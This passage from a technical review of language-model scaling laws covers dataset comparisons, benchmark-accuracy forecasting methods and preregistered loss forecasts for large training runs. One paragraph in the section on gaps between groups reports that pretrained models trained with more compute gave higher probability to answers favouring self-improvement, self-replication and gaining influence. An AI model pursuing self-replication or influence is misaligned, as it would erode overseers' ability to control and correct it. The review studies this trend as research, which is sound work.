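| SlimPajama | Mixed sources | 1.97 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Educational text and code | 1.53 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| ProofPile 2 | Math and science | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
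| StarCoder | Code | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

The same runs give nearly equal exponents under the first formula, but under the additive one, code and math have lower exponents than web text. With a thousand times more compute, an exponent of 0.50 implies a model 32 times larger, while an exponent of 0.45 implies one 22 times larger.

A good fit of the loss-to-loss relation doesn't show that two datasets have the same best model size. Losses barely change near the best size, so the relation can predict every loss to within a percent even when the best sizes differ noticeably. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same split of compute for C4 and GitHub code, but *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) cites other studies in which the best split varied with the data source. The same best size is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a new dataset,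 but only an assumption.

### Carrying a scaling law to a new dataset

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested how many runs are needed to get a scaling law for a new dataset. They trained only eight models on the new dataset, paired them with models trained on another dataset, and used the pairs to translate the other dataset's scaling law to the new one. For comparison, they fitted a new law to the eight models alone.

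Measured on all 88 models for the new dataset, the translated laws had an average R² between 0.986 and 0.991, only slightly below the 0.987 to 0.992 for laws fitted to all 88 models. The laws fitted to eight models alone ranged from 0.450 to 0.975. Translation clearly makes better use of a few runs, although R² is a lenient measure and these models were all in the small range. The translated law also takes its best model size from the old dataset, so it can't show that the new data needs a different model size.

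Another loss-to-loss relation compares a single model's loss on its own training data with its loss on another text. It also follows a shifted power law, but the floor for the second text depends on the model's training data. For the correct answers in HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the fitted floor was 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb and 2.48 for models trained on StarCoder. Differences like this produce the unequal floors in the crossing example.

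The curves also show where further training on the same data stops helping. As models trained on FineWeb got better at predicting web pages, their loss on code fell more and more slowly. So the roughly constant gap in loss that Kaplan and colleagues found between kinds of English text doesn't extend to code.

### What moves the loss-to-loss curve

*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) tested which training choices change the relation between a model's losses on two texts. It used more than 6,000 checkpoints, from its own runs and from public models. As a model trains, its checkpoints trace a curve on a plot of one loss against the other. If a change in the training setup doesn't affect the relation, the new checkpoints fall on the same curve, though perhaps at different points.

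Changing the training data moved the curve a lot. The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has a very different design that carries information forward in a fixed-size memory.

| Model | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
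| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 4.05 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 4.13 |

All four models predict FineWeb-Edu about equally well, but the two trained on C4 are much worse on the Pile. Switching between Llama and Mamba makes a difference of at most 0.08. Even removing duplicates from the Pile moved the curve slightly.

Most other choices had little or no visible effect:

- Changing the tokenizer made only a minor difference when Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured losses in bits per byte.
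- Model size and context lengths from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens did not move the curve.
- Neither did a tenfold change in learning rate, a change in weight decay, or a switch from a cosine schedule to a constant rate with a cooldown.

One group of public models did not fit the pattern, as its curve differed from those of other models trained on the same data. This may be because the models in this group used the same parameters to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, but Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test that explanation.

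Architecture and training settings still matter because they can greatly change how much compute a model needs to reach a given point on the curve. A plot of loss against compute shows this effect.

The finding about schedules makes unfinished runs more useful here than on a compute plot. A high learning rate raises a checkpoint's losses on both texts, but if the schedule doesn't move the curve, the checkpoint stays on it. However, Mayilvahanan and colleagues also estimated the irreducible losses from checkpoints in the middle of cosine schedules, which could bias the fitted constants. They accepted this risk because they lacked the compute for thousands of separate runs and mainly wanted to see which changes moved the curve. The earliest checkpoints, which had the highest losses, sometimes didn't fit the power law.

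### Ranking 25 data recipes

Many teams choose data by training one small model on each recipe and using the recipe that does best, without fitting any formula. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025) measured how often this works, using 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. The models cover 25 data recipes and 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The recipes use public datasets such as C4, DCLM and FineWeb, and differ in their sources, filtering, deduplication and mixing.

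Ranking 25 data recipes with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted the better recipe in about 80% of the 300 possible pairs, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. The better recipe in a pair was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Each 150-million-parameter model used about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model.

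Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes. Most predicted the loss from compute and then converted it to accuracy. For the same total compute, none was better for choosing a recipe than ranking the recipes at a single size. A fit needs models of at least three sizes for each recipe, and the same compute could train one larger model instead.

Every run in the test used 100 tokens per parameter, so model size (N) and data (D) always grew together. This put formulas with separate terms for N and D at a disadvantage, because the fit had little information to separate their effects. One such formula had an average relative error of 231%, but the results don't rule out that these formulas could predict better if fit to a well-designed set of runs.

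Comparing intermediate checkpoints identified the better recipe as often as comparing finished models that had used the same compute. An unfinished learning-rate schedule raises the loss, but a ranking compares models of the same size at the same point in the same schedule, so the extra loss is probably similar for every recipe and mostly cancels. A team can therefore compare recipes partway through training, even when the losses would be too high for a scaling-law fit.

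Ranking recipes at one model size can't show whether their trends will cross at larger sizes. Such rankings still had a high success rate, which suggests that crossings that changed the final order were fairly uncommon among these recipes. The measured trends did cross often, but Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell real crossings from noise.

The 80% figure applies to these recipes, trained at 100 tokens per parameter, and to target models with 1 billion parameters. It would be lower for a set of nearly identical recipes and higher for a set with obvious failures. Magnusson and colleagues chose training settings by model size and did not tune them for each recipe. Wang and colleagues criticize this practice because developers normally tune a large model for the data they have chosen, and that tuning could change how the recipes rank.

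### Why a good fit can rank datasets wrongly

A prediction error that is small compared with the loss can be large compared with the difference in loss between two datasets. In the crossing example, A's loss at 10^21 FLOP is 0.062 lower than B's, a difference of 2.7%. If one fit overestimates A's loss by 1.5% and another underestimates B's by 1.5%, the predicted losses are 2.361 for A and 2.353 for B, which incorrectly ranks B ahead of A.

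If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, the predictions put the datasets in the wrong order about 3% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, this rises to about 23%. The additive formula's average error on the largest Farseer runs was also 2.5%.

In practice, prediction errors for different datasets are rarely independent. If every prediction is too high by the same amount, the ranking is still perfect. A method with a larger average error can therefore rank datasets better than one with a smaller error, which is why Magnusson and colleagues measured prediction error and ranking accuracy separately. Their most accurate extrapolations were off by about 3 percentage points of accuracy on average. For some recipes, the large models' scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points across seeds.

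The irreducible loss is a common source of errors that don't cancel. Suppose a fit estimates dataset A's irreducible loss as 2.15 instead of 2.10 and its coefficient as 0.85 instead of 0.90. The predicted loss is still 3.00 at 10^18 FLOP and changes by only 0.03 at 10^17. But the point where the predicted loss curves for A and B cross moves from 7.6 × 10^18 to 3.2 × 10^19 FLOP. For budgets between those two values, the fit predicts a lower loss for the wrong dataset.

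Pairing the runs can reduce such errors. If each model trained on A has a counterpart trained on B with the same size, number of tokens and schedule, researchers can fit the difference in loss directly, and errors that affect both models equally cancel. Random differences between the runs remain, so the difference in loss has to be larger than the seed noise. The largest pairs should also be as close as possible to the compute budget of interest.

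### Adding data quality to the formula

Instead of fitting each dataset separately, some researchers put data quality into the scaling law. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, propose

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

Q is a quality score between 0 and 1, where 1 means clean data, and γ sets how much quality matters. Lower quality raises the data penalty, as if the dataset were smaller.

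They tested the formula by corrupting clean text. In the language-modeling experiment, they took samples of C4 with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens and corrupted between 0% and 50% of the passages by replacing half of the tokens in each with random ones. A dataset with 25% of its passages corrupted had a Q of 0.75. They ran each combination of the three dataset sizes and seven quality levels three times, for 63 runs in total. They did another 63 runs on English-to-German translation, where they blanked out tokens instead of replacing them with random ones.

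The formula fit the results well. With a billion tokens, the loss on clean test text rose from 3.82 at Q = 1 to about 3.95 at Q = 0.5. The fitted γ was 0.40 for language modeling and 0.17 for translation. Simple theories give exponents of 1 or more, so Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that models tolerate corruption better than those theories predict.

That conclusion doesn't follow for language modeling. The data penalty depends on D^β·Q^γ, which equals (D·Q^(γ/β))^β. D tokens of quality Q are therefore equivalent to D·Q^(γ/β) clean tokens, and γ/β is the exponent to compare with the theories. With β at 0.40, it is about 1.0. A dataset with half of its passages corrupted was equivalent to about half as many clean tokens, so the corrupted passages contributed almost nothing. For translation, β was 0.25 and the exponent is 0.69, so a dataset with the same level of corruption was equivalent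 to about 62% as many clean tokens, which means that models did learn something from the corrupted passages.

The experiments did not test the formula's size penalty, because each task used a single model size. The penalty was therefore a constant that the fit could not separate from E. The estimate of γ also depended on the learning rate. It was about 0.39 at the two middle settings but 0.18 at a very high rate and 0.04 at a very low one.

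It is also unclear how well random tokens represent low-quality data. To check their method, Subramanyam and colleagues used another model to measure how close in meaning corrupted passages were to the clean originals. The similarity fell steadily as they added noise. This confirms that more noise does more damage to a passage, but the check included no real low-quality text. Spam, duplicated pages and machine-written filler are usually fluent, so a model can learn to predict them well without learning much that helps on the test text.

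For real datasets, Subramanyam and colleagues suggest combining measures of noise, coverage, repetition and synthetic text into one score, Q. They did not test whether this score predicts losses on real data. If researchers instead choose Q to match a dataset's measured losses, Q is another fitted constant, and they can't use it to predict losses before training on that data.

A single quality score also can't represent the crossing example. At any model size and number of tokens, the formula predicts lower loss for the dataset with the higher Q, and all datasets approach the same floor. One score can't cover different test texts either, since code may be excellent training data for predicting code and poor data for predicting novels. Separate floors and coefficients for each dataset and test text can describe both cases, but fitting them takes new training runs for every dataset.

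## From loss to benchmark scores

People who choose between models mostly look at benchmark scores, so they need a forecast of those scores as well as of loss. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and accuracy is the share a model answers correctly.

Accuracy is harder to fit than loss. On questions with four options, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing, and it can stay there while its loss improves a lot. Accuracy then climbs, and levels off when the model has few questions left to get right. Measurements from the flat start contain little information about when the climb will begin. Many test sets are also small. OpenBookQA has 500 science questions, so the accuracy of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points from the choice of questions alone. At the same accuracy, the standard error on MMLU, which has 14,042 exam questions in 57 subjects,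 is 0.4 points.

Accuracy doesn't always rise as models grow. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites tasks on which scores jump suddenly, fall, or fall and then recover. In a meta-analysis of published results, Lourie and colleagues found that performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases.

### One question, five models

Suppose five models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, answer the same four-option question. The table gives invented probabilities for each answer.

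| Training compute (FLOP) | Correct answer | Strongest wrong answer | Other two together | Correct answer's share of the four | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 17% | 0 |
| 10^19 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 20% | 0 |
| 10^20 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 25% | 0 |
| 10^21 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 36% | 0 |
| 10^22 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 57% | 1 |

The probabilities don't add up to 1 because the model could also continue with other text. The probability of the correct answer doubles in every row, so its negative logarithm falls by 0.69 each time. The score is 0 for the first four models because a wrong answer is still more probable. If the probability of the top wrong answer had also doubled in every row, the score would still be 0 in the last one, even though the loss on the correct answer would be the same.

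*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using models and checkpoints from five families. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between models' scores and their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The proportion fell to about 40% when the score was the correct answer's share of the total probability of the available options. Scoring the top answer as right or wrong weakened the correlations further.

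The Brier score, a smoother metric that adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, tracked compute no better than the correct answer's share of the probability did. A good forecast of accuracy therefore also has to account for how the probabilities of the wrong answers change.

Averaging over a benchmark helps because different questions flip from wrong to right at different amounts of compute. If the flips are spread out, thousands of sudden steps add up to a gradual S-shaped curve.

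### Two fits in a chain

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predict benchmark accuracy in two steps. They first predict the loss on the benchmark's correct answers from the number of parameters N and training tokens D, then convert this task loss into accuracy.

They fitted both steps to a model ladder, a set of models of increasing size trained by one recipe. The models had 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion non-embedding parameters. They trained each size at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for 16 runs in total. The targets were two models from the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 3.2% of the compute of the smaller target and 1.3%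 of the larger.

The task loss is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the additive formula from Hoffmann and colleagues to each benchmark separately. For the second, they used a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b − a/(1 + e^(−k(L − m)))

L is the task loss, m is the loss at the middle of the curve, k sets how steep the curve is, and a and b set its height. For MMLU, the fit gave

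accuracy = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

At a very high loss, the sigmoid gives an accuracy of 26%, about the same as guessing. Lowering the loss from 1.2 to 1.0 raises accuracy from 30% to 36%, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 raises accuracy from 48% to 65%. The first step's fitted loss floor for MMLU is 0.45, where the sigmoid gives 77%. Taken literally, the two fits imply that this recipe would not exceed 77% at any scale. But none of the ladder models came near that part of the curve, and Bhagia and colleagues set the top of the curve partly by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

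These were the errors for the two targets. The loss errors are relative, and the accuracy errors are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Loss error, 7 billion | Accuracy error, 7 billion | Accuracy error, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1.3% | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 4.3% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
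| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 11.7% | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 1.3% | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 13.3% | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 7.0% | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average was about 4 points for both models. The first step fitted the ladder's own losses to within 1.2% on every benchmark, so nobody could have told from the fit that the predicted loss on ARC-Easy would be off by 13%.

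The same ladder also predicted benchmark scores for a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, which used more than 200 times the ladder's total compute. The errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa. Shrinking the ladder increased the errors more. When the ladder used only 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Using larger models in the ladder improved the predictions more than training them for longer.

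Bhagia and colleagues also looked for a way to tell in advance which benchmarks would be hard to predict. They measured how much the task loss varied over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder run, and found that this variation had a correlation of 0.82 with the second step's error for the smaller target. Without Winogrande, a noisy benchmark that they had left out of the main results, the correlation over the other nine benchmarks falls to about 0.33.

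### Why the checkpoints go into the second step

The sigmoid fit used about 1,400 points, most of them from intermediate checkpoints. The first step used a single point per run, the average loss over that run's last five checkpoints.

The first step predicts the loss of finished runs from N and D, so checkpoints from the middle of a cosine schedule would bias the fit. The second step uses the loss and accuracy of the same checkpoint. An unfinished schedule makes both worse, and Bhagia and colleagues found that intermediate and final checkpoints tended to fall on the same curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found the same for their loss-to-loss curves.

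The checkpoints also fill in the curve between the 16 final models. However, the 1,400 checkpoints are not independent measurements, and they can't extend the curve below the lowest loss the ladder reached. Bhagia and colleagues reduced noise by dropping the first 10% of each run and averaging neighboring checkpoints in groups of five.

Merging the two steps into one formula loses this advantage, because the formula predicts accuracy from N and D and again needs finished runs. The merged formula had seven constants to fit to 16 data points, and its average error for the targets was more than 30 points.

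Another choice is which loss to use as the intermediate step. Schaeffer and colleagues' results suggest that a loss that includes the wrong answers should predict accuracy better. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from the targets' true losses, including the wrong answers reduced the average error from 3.6% to 2.75%. But this loss covers a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponded to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. Tiny errors in the predicted loss therefore became large errors in accuracy, and the full two-step prediction missed MMLU by about 10 points. Ordinary loss on C4 web text gave a lower average error than task loss, at roughly 2 points for the smaller target and 3.5 for the larger. However, it did worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions.

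All of these results use a format in which the model scores the text of each answer without seeing the alternatives. In the more common letter format, the prompt lists the options and the model picks A, B, C or D. Models with fewer than several billion parameters mostly guess in this format, so the ladder could not predict the targets' scores. The two target models also guessed at first, then improved suddenly after about 70,000 training steps for the smaller and 20,000 for the larger.

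Bhagia and colleagues therefore fitted the second step for MMLU to checkpoints of the target models taken after the jump. The final predictions were within 0.4 points of the actual scores, but the fit needed about half of the smaller target's training run and a quarter of the larger one's.

Changing the format can avoid part of this trade-off. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that with letter answers, scale explained 28% of the variation in MMLU loss, and the highest accuracy was 82.0%. With answer texts alone, scale explained 68% of the variation, but the highest accuracy was 57.7%. When the prompt listed the options and the model scored each letter together with its text, scale explained 61% of the variation, and the highest accuracy was 81.3%.

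### Predicting an average over many tasks

In an earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2025, first released in 2024), Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues predicted average performance across benchmarks rather than performance on single benchmarks. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets, C4, RedPajama and RefinedWeb. Many of the models were overtrained, meaning that they were trained on far more tokens per parameter than would give the lowest loss for the compute. Developers overtrain because a smaller model takes less compute to run.

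If α and β are equal in the additive formula, writing M for tokens per parameter turns it into

L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η), with η = α/2

The reducible loss falls as the same power of compute for any fixed M, and overtraining only shifts the line upward. Gadre and colleagues saw these parallel lines in their data. They used five small runs totalling 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP to predict, with an error of 0.7%, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, which took 300 times as much compute.

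They then related the average error rate on 17 tasks to loss on C4 text:

error rate = ε − k·e^(−γL)

This fit needed one more run, with 1.4 billion parameters, which raised the compute to 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The table shows how far the predictions for a 6.9-billion-parameter model were off, as a percentage of the measured error rate.

| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
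|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

An average is easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and typically 4 points in size, the predicted average would be off by about 1 point.

The 0.05% error is still partly luck. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter run out of the fit raised it to 10.64%, and the prediction for the heavily overtrained model was off by 3.6%. Gadre and colleagues also kept only tasks on which a model of about 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance, so the study provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack.

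### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the step through loss is unnecessary. This Apple study first rescales accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. With Q for the rescaled accuracy, the formula for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter is

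−ln Q = A/C^α

This power law produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose Q is 1% at some compute budget and α is 0.30, so that −ln Q halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Q then rises to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and 87% over the next five tenfold increases. On a test with four options, the ordinary accuracy rises from 26% to 33%, 49%, 67%, 81% and 90%.

Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the direct formula to runs with at most 6 × 10^21 FLOP and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much. The average relative error was 1.96%, compared with 6.35% for a two-step fit with a sigmoid and 6.67% for one with a straight line. In another table, which covers all twelve benchmarks, the direct formula's average error is 4.7%. The average for the six multiple-choice benchmarks is 1.9%, which suggests that the comparison with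 the two-step method used mostly tasks of this kind. The largest errors were 13.4% on LBPP, a set of programming problems, and 9.7% on GSM8K, a set of math problems.

They attribute the two-step method's worse predictions to compounding errors. The sigmoid can magnify an error in the predicted loss. At the steepest points of Bhagia and colleagues' curves, an error of 0.01 in task loss changes accuracy by 2.3 points on HellaSwag, 0.9 on MMLU and 0.5 on CommonsenseQA. On ARC-Easy, the second step was off by 4.5% even with the true loss of the 7-billion-parameter target, and by 9.4% with the predicted loss.

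But compounding may not be the whole explanation, because the sigmoid version of the two-step fit was worse than the direct formula even before any extrapolation. Its average R² on the fitted runs was 0.974, compared with 0.986 for the direct formula. These averages don't support Krajewski and colleagues' statement that the two-step fits often matched the fitted runs better and only failed beyond them.

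The two studies also extrapolated over very different ranges. Bhagia and colleagues' main targets used about 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest ladder run, and had more tokens per parameter than any ladder model. Krajewski and colleagues' largest fitted runs each used about as much compute as the entire ladder, and their test models were at most 6.7 times larger. The direct method's lower error is therefore not evidence that it would do better when extrapolating to 200 times the compute.

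The direct method needs only an accuracy score from each model, so it works for programming tasks, where a model passes if its code runs correctly and there is no single correct answer on which to measure loss. The two-step method can use more data from each run, because intermediate checkpoints can help fit the sigmoid. A direct fit at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters requires a separate run for every point, because an intermediate checkpoint has the wrong ratio and hasn't finished its learning rate schedule.

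For other ratios, Krajewski and colleagues replace A/C^α with A/N^α + B/D^β. This version had an average error of 6.4% on held-out runs. Both versions work only above a minimum scale that depends on the task. For the main test, they excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fits, so the formula can't predict when a model scoring near chance will start to improve.

### Predicting the rest of a run

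The early checkpoints of a large training run can help predict its final performance. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) give each checkpoint worked solutions from stronger models and measure how well it predicts them token by token. One measure is how often the solution's next token is among the checkpoint's five most probable tokens. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still get better at predicting the tokens of a solution, so this measure can improve while accuracy is flat.

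They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter run and predicted accuracy on ten benchmarks at step 1.4 million. The average error was 2.4 points with the new measures, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with compute. On HellaSwag, the curve based on loss fitted the early checkpoints well, but its prediction was 9 points too high. On ARC-Easy, however, loss was nearly exact and the new measures were off by 5 points. All ten predictions are for the same run, and the best measure differed from task to task.

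Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, replace the formula with a neural network of 19.5 million parameters, trained to continue accuracy curves. Its inputs are a run's accuracies so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities that the latest checkpoint assigns to 256,000 tokens of test text. It predicts a range for the accuracy at a chosen later point.

Hu and colleagues trained the network on data from DataDecide, a public collection built for comparing data recipes. They used 144 training runs, one for each combination of six model sizes and 24 datasets, and 66 tasks, which gave 9,504 accuracy curves. When tested on new runs, the network predicted the rest of each run from its first 20%. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard sigmoid that predicts accuracy from loss.

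The tests covered several kinds of unfamiliar run:

- runs with a new random seed
- runs on C4, which Hu and colleagues had kept out of the training data
- Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, when the network had trained only on runs of up to 1 billion
- a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with recurrent layers

The network had the lowest average error in every case. The sigmoid's error was about four times as high on Pythia and the mixed model as on new seeds. In another test, Hu and colleagues withheld 13 tasks from the network's training, and it predicted them better than sigmoids fitted to those tasks. The network's ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. It correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher accuracy 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the sigmoid.

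Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoid an advantage by supplying the true later losses, which a real forecaster would not have. But they fitted it to other runs and did not use the accuracies already observed in the run it was predicting. A version of the network given only those accuracies, without token probabilities, achieved about 90% of the improvement. Shifting each sigmoid to pass through the run's early accuracies might have closed part of the gap, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

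Adding the average probability over the test text didn't help, while the individual token probabilities supplied the remaining 10%. Two models with the same average loss can predict different tokens well, and some of that difference evidently matters for accuracy. The network's task is also easier than the ladder's. It extrapolates from 20% of a run's compute to the end, a factor of five, and can't predict the results of a model whose training hasn't started.

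### Gaps between groups

Averaging smooths a trend, but it can hide that some parts of a test improve more slowly than others. Suppose 90% of a test text comes from group A and 10% from group B. If more compute lowers the loss from 1.00 to 0.80 on A and from 1.10 to 1.05 on B, the average loss falls by 18%, but the gap between B's loss and A's grows from 10% to 31% of A's loss.

Held and colleagues fit the ratio between two groups directly. If each group's loss follows a power law, so does the ratio:

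G = γ·C^Δ

γ sets the initial gap. Δ is the baseline group's exponent minus the other group's, so the gap narrows if Δ is negative and widens if it is positive. They applied this to 255 models trained with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, 85 on each of three datasets.

On MMLU, the gaps in loss between subjects narrowed. For models trained on CommonPile, a collection of openly licensed text, the loss on humanities questions started 29% above the loss on science and engineering questions and ended within 5% of it. For models trained on DCLM, the gap shrank from 21% to 12%.

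Held and colleagues measured loss on comparable samples of English writing from several countries. Loss fell for every country, but at different rates. With each tenfold increase in compute, Canadian English caught up with US English by 0.3% to 0.5%, Singaporean English hardly moved relative to it, and Sri Lankan English fell behind by 0.5% to 0.9%. Nigerian English also fell behind. Models trained on CommonPile were initially slightly worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian writing, but the order reversed at 6 × 10^19 FLOP. Countries with more English speakers online tended to catch up faster, with a correlation of at least 0.82 across ten countries. This fits the idea that groups with more text in the training data gain more from scale, although the number of people online is only a rough stand-in for the amount of text.

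Averages can also hide trends in opposite directions. On a set of statements about risky AI behavior, models trained with more compute assigned higher probability to answers in favor of self-improvement, self-replication and gaining influence. The probability of answers in favor of scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or fell. These results come from the text predictions of small pretrained models, so they are weak evidence about how a deployed system would act.

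For the regional texts, Held and colleagues also varied model size and training length separately. Increasing model size changed the gaps much as increasing compute did. Training a 40-million-parameter model on more tokens lowered the loss for every region but barely changed the gaps. Someone looking only at checkpoints from a single run could therefore conclude that a gap is permanent when it would narrow or widen in larger models.

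## Forecasting larger models from controlled runs and from published ones

A team that trains its own small models can hold the data, schedule and optimizer settings fixed, then test its fit on a larger run. Outside researchers often have only published models, which differ in all of these as well as in compute. Fits to controlled runs have forecast much more accurately, but each covers only one training recipe.

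### A forecast registered in advance

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its experiments while they are still running. In May 2026 it released Delphi, a suite of language models trained with budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The model card for one of them, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, describes the team's preregistered forecast of the largest run's final loss. The largest run trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. Its loss was within 0.2% of the forecast, although the fit used only runs with about 300 times less compute.

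The refitted Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of how small a 0.2% error is, though its constants come from other data. It predicts that the best loss falls from 2.42 at 3 × 10^20 FLOP to 2.04 at 10^23 FLOP. At 10^23 FLOP, that error is about 0.004, or about 1% of the fall. Seed noise alone could produce an error of this size.

Delphi's recipe removes several problems that make runs hard to compare. Every model trains on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematical writing. The learning rate warms up over the first 10% of the run and falls linearly to zero over the last 20%, so all the final models have had the same cooldown. A fixed rule scales the learning rate with the number of tokens to the power −0.3, so going from 7 billion to 600 billion tokens cuts it to about a quarter, before any adjustment for model and batch size. The optimizer also keeps the overall size of each weight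 matrix constant, which makes weight decay unnecessary and leaves one less setting to tune.

Registration matters because a fit involves many choices, such as which runs to include and which formula to use, and a researcher who already knows the large model's loss may favor the ones that happen to predict it. One accurate forecast could still be luck, but Marin also held out the best models at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP and trained several seeds, so others can check the fit at more than one point.

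Marin also used the two-step method to forecast scores on MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and the math test GSM8K. The 0.2% figure applies only to the loss, not to these scores. Below about 10^21 FLOP, Delphi's scores on such tests stay near chance even as the probabilities of the correct answers improve. Marin could therefore use the small runs to estimate how those probabilities change with compute, but not how they turn into correct answers. For the second step, it fitted a sigmoid to models from outside the suite. The benchmark forecasts assume that Delphi models convert probabilities into scores in the same way as those models, which were trained with other data and recipes.

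The recipe is also designed to minimize loss for a given training budget, and Marin warns that an overtrained smaller model may be better if the model will be used heavily. Delphi's data is mostly English. Its models have had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, so the forecasts don't cover the effects of either.

### Later forecasts for mixture-of-experts models

Marin's next large models were mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. One has 129 billion parameters but uses 16 billion for each token. Its preregistered forecast was a loss of 2.252 (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*), and its final loss was within 1% of that (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*).

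Loss changes slowly with compute at this scale, so a loss forecast that is accurate to 1% can still be a poor guide to how much compute a given loss requires. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model at 10^23 FLOP would need about 11% more compute to lower its loss by 0.2%, and about 73% more to lower it by 1%.

The mixture-of-experts recipe also shows how quickly a scaling law can become outdated. Hall reports that the recipe was 6.7 times as efficient as Delphi's in theory, and 3.6 times as efficient on the chips Marin used. In the Chinchilla formula, 6.7 times as much compute lowers the loss at 10^23 FLOP by about 3%. Delphi's law would therefore have overestimated the new model's loss by roughly 3%, about 15 times its error on the model it was built to predict.

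The model in a third run, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters, uses 2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Snowball's loss was also within 1% of the target. Dial warns against comparing Snowball's training loss with the 129-billion-parameter model's, because Snowball's data contained more code, which is easier to predict.

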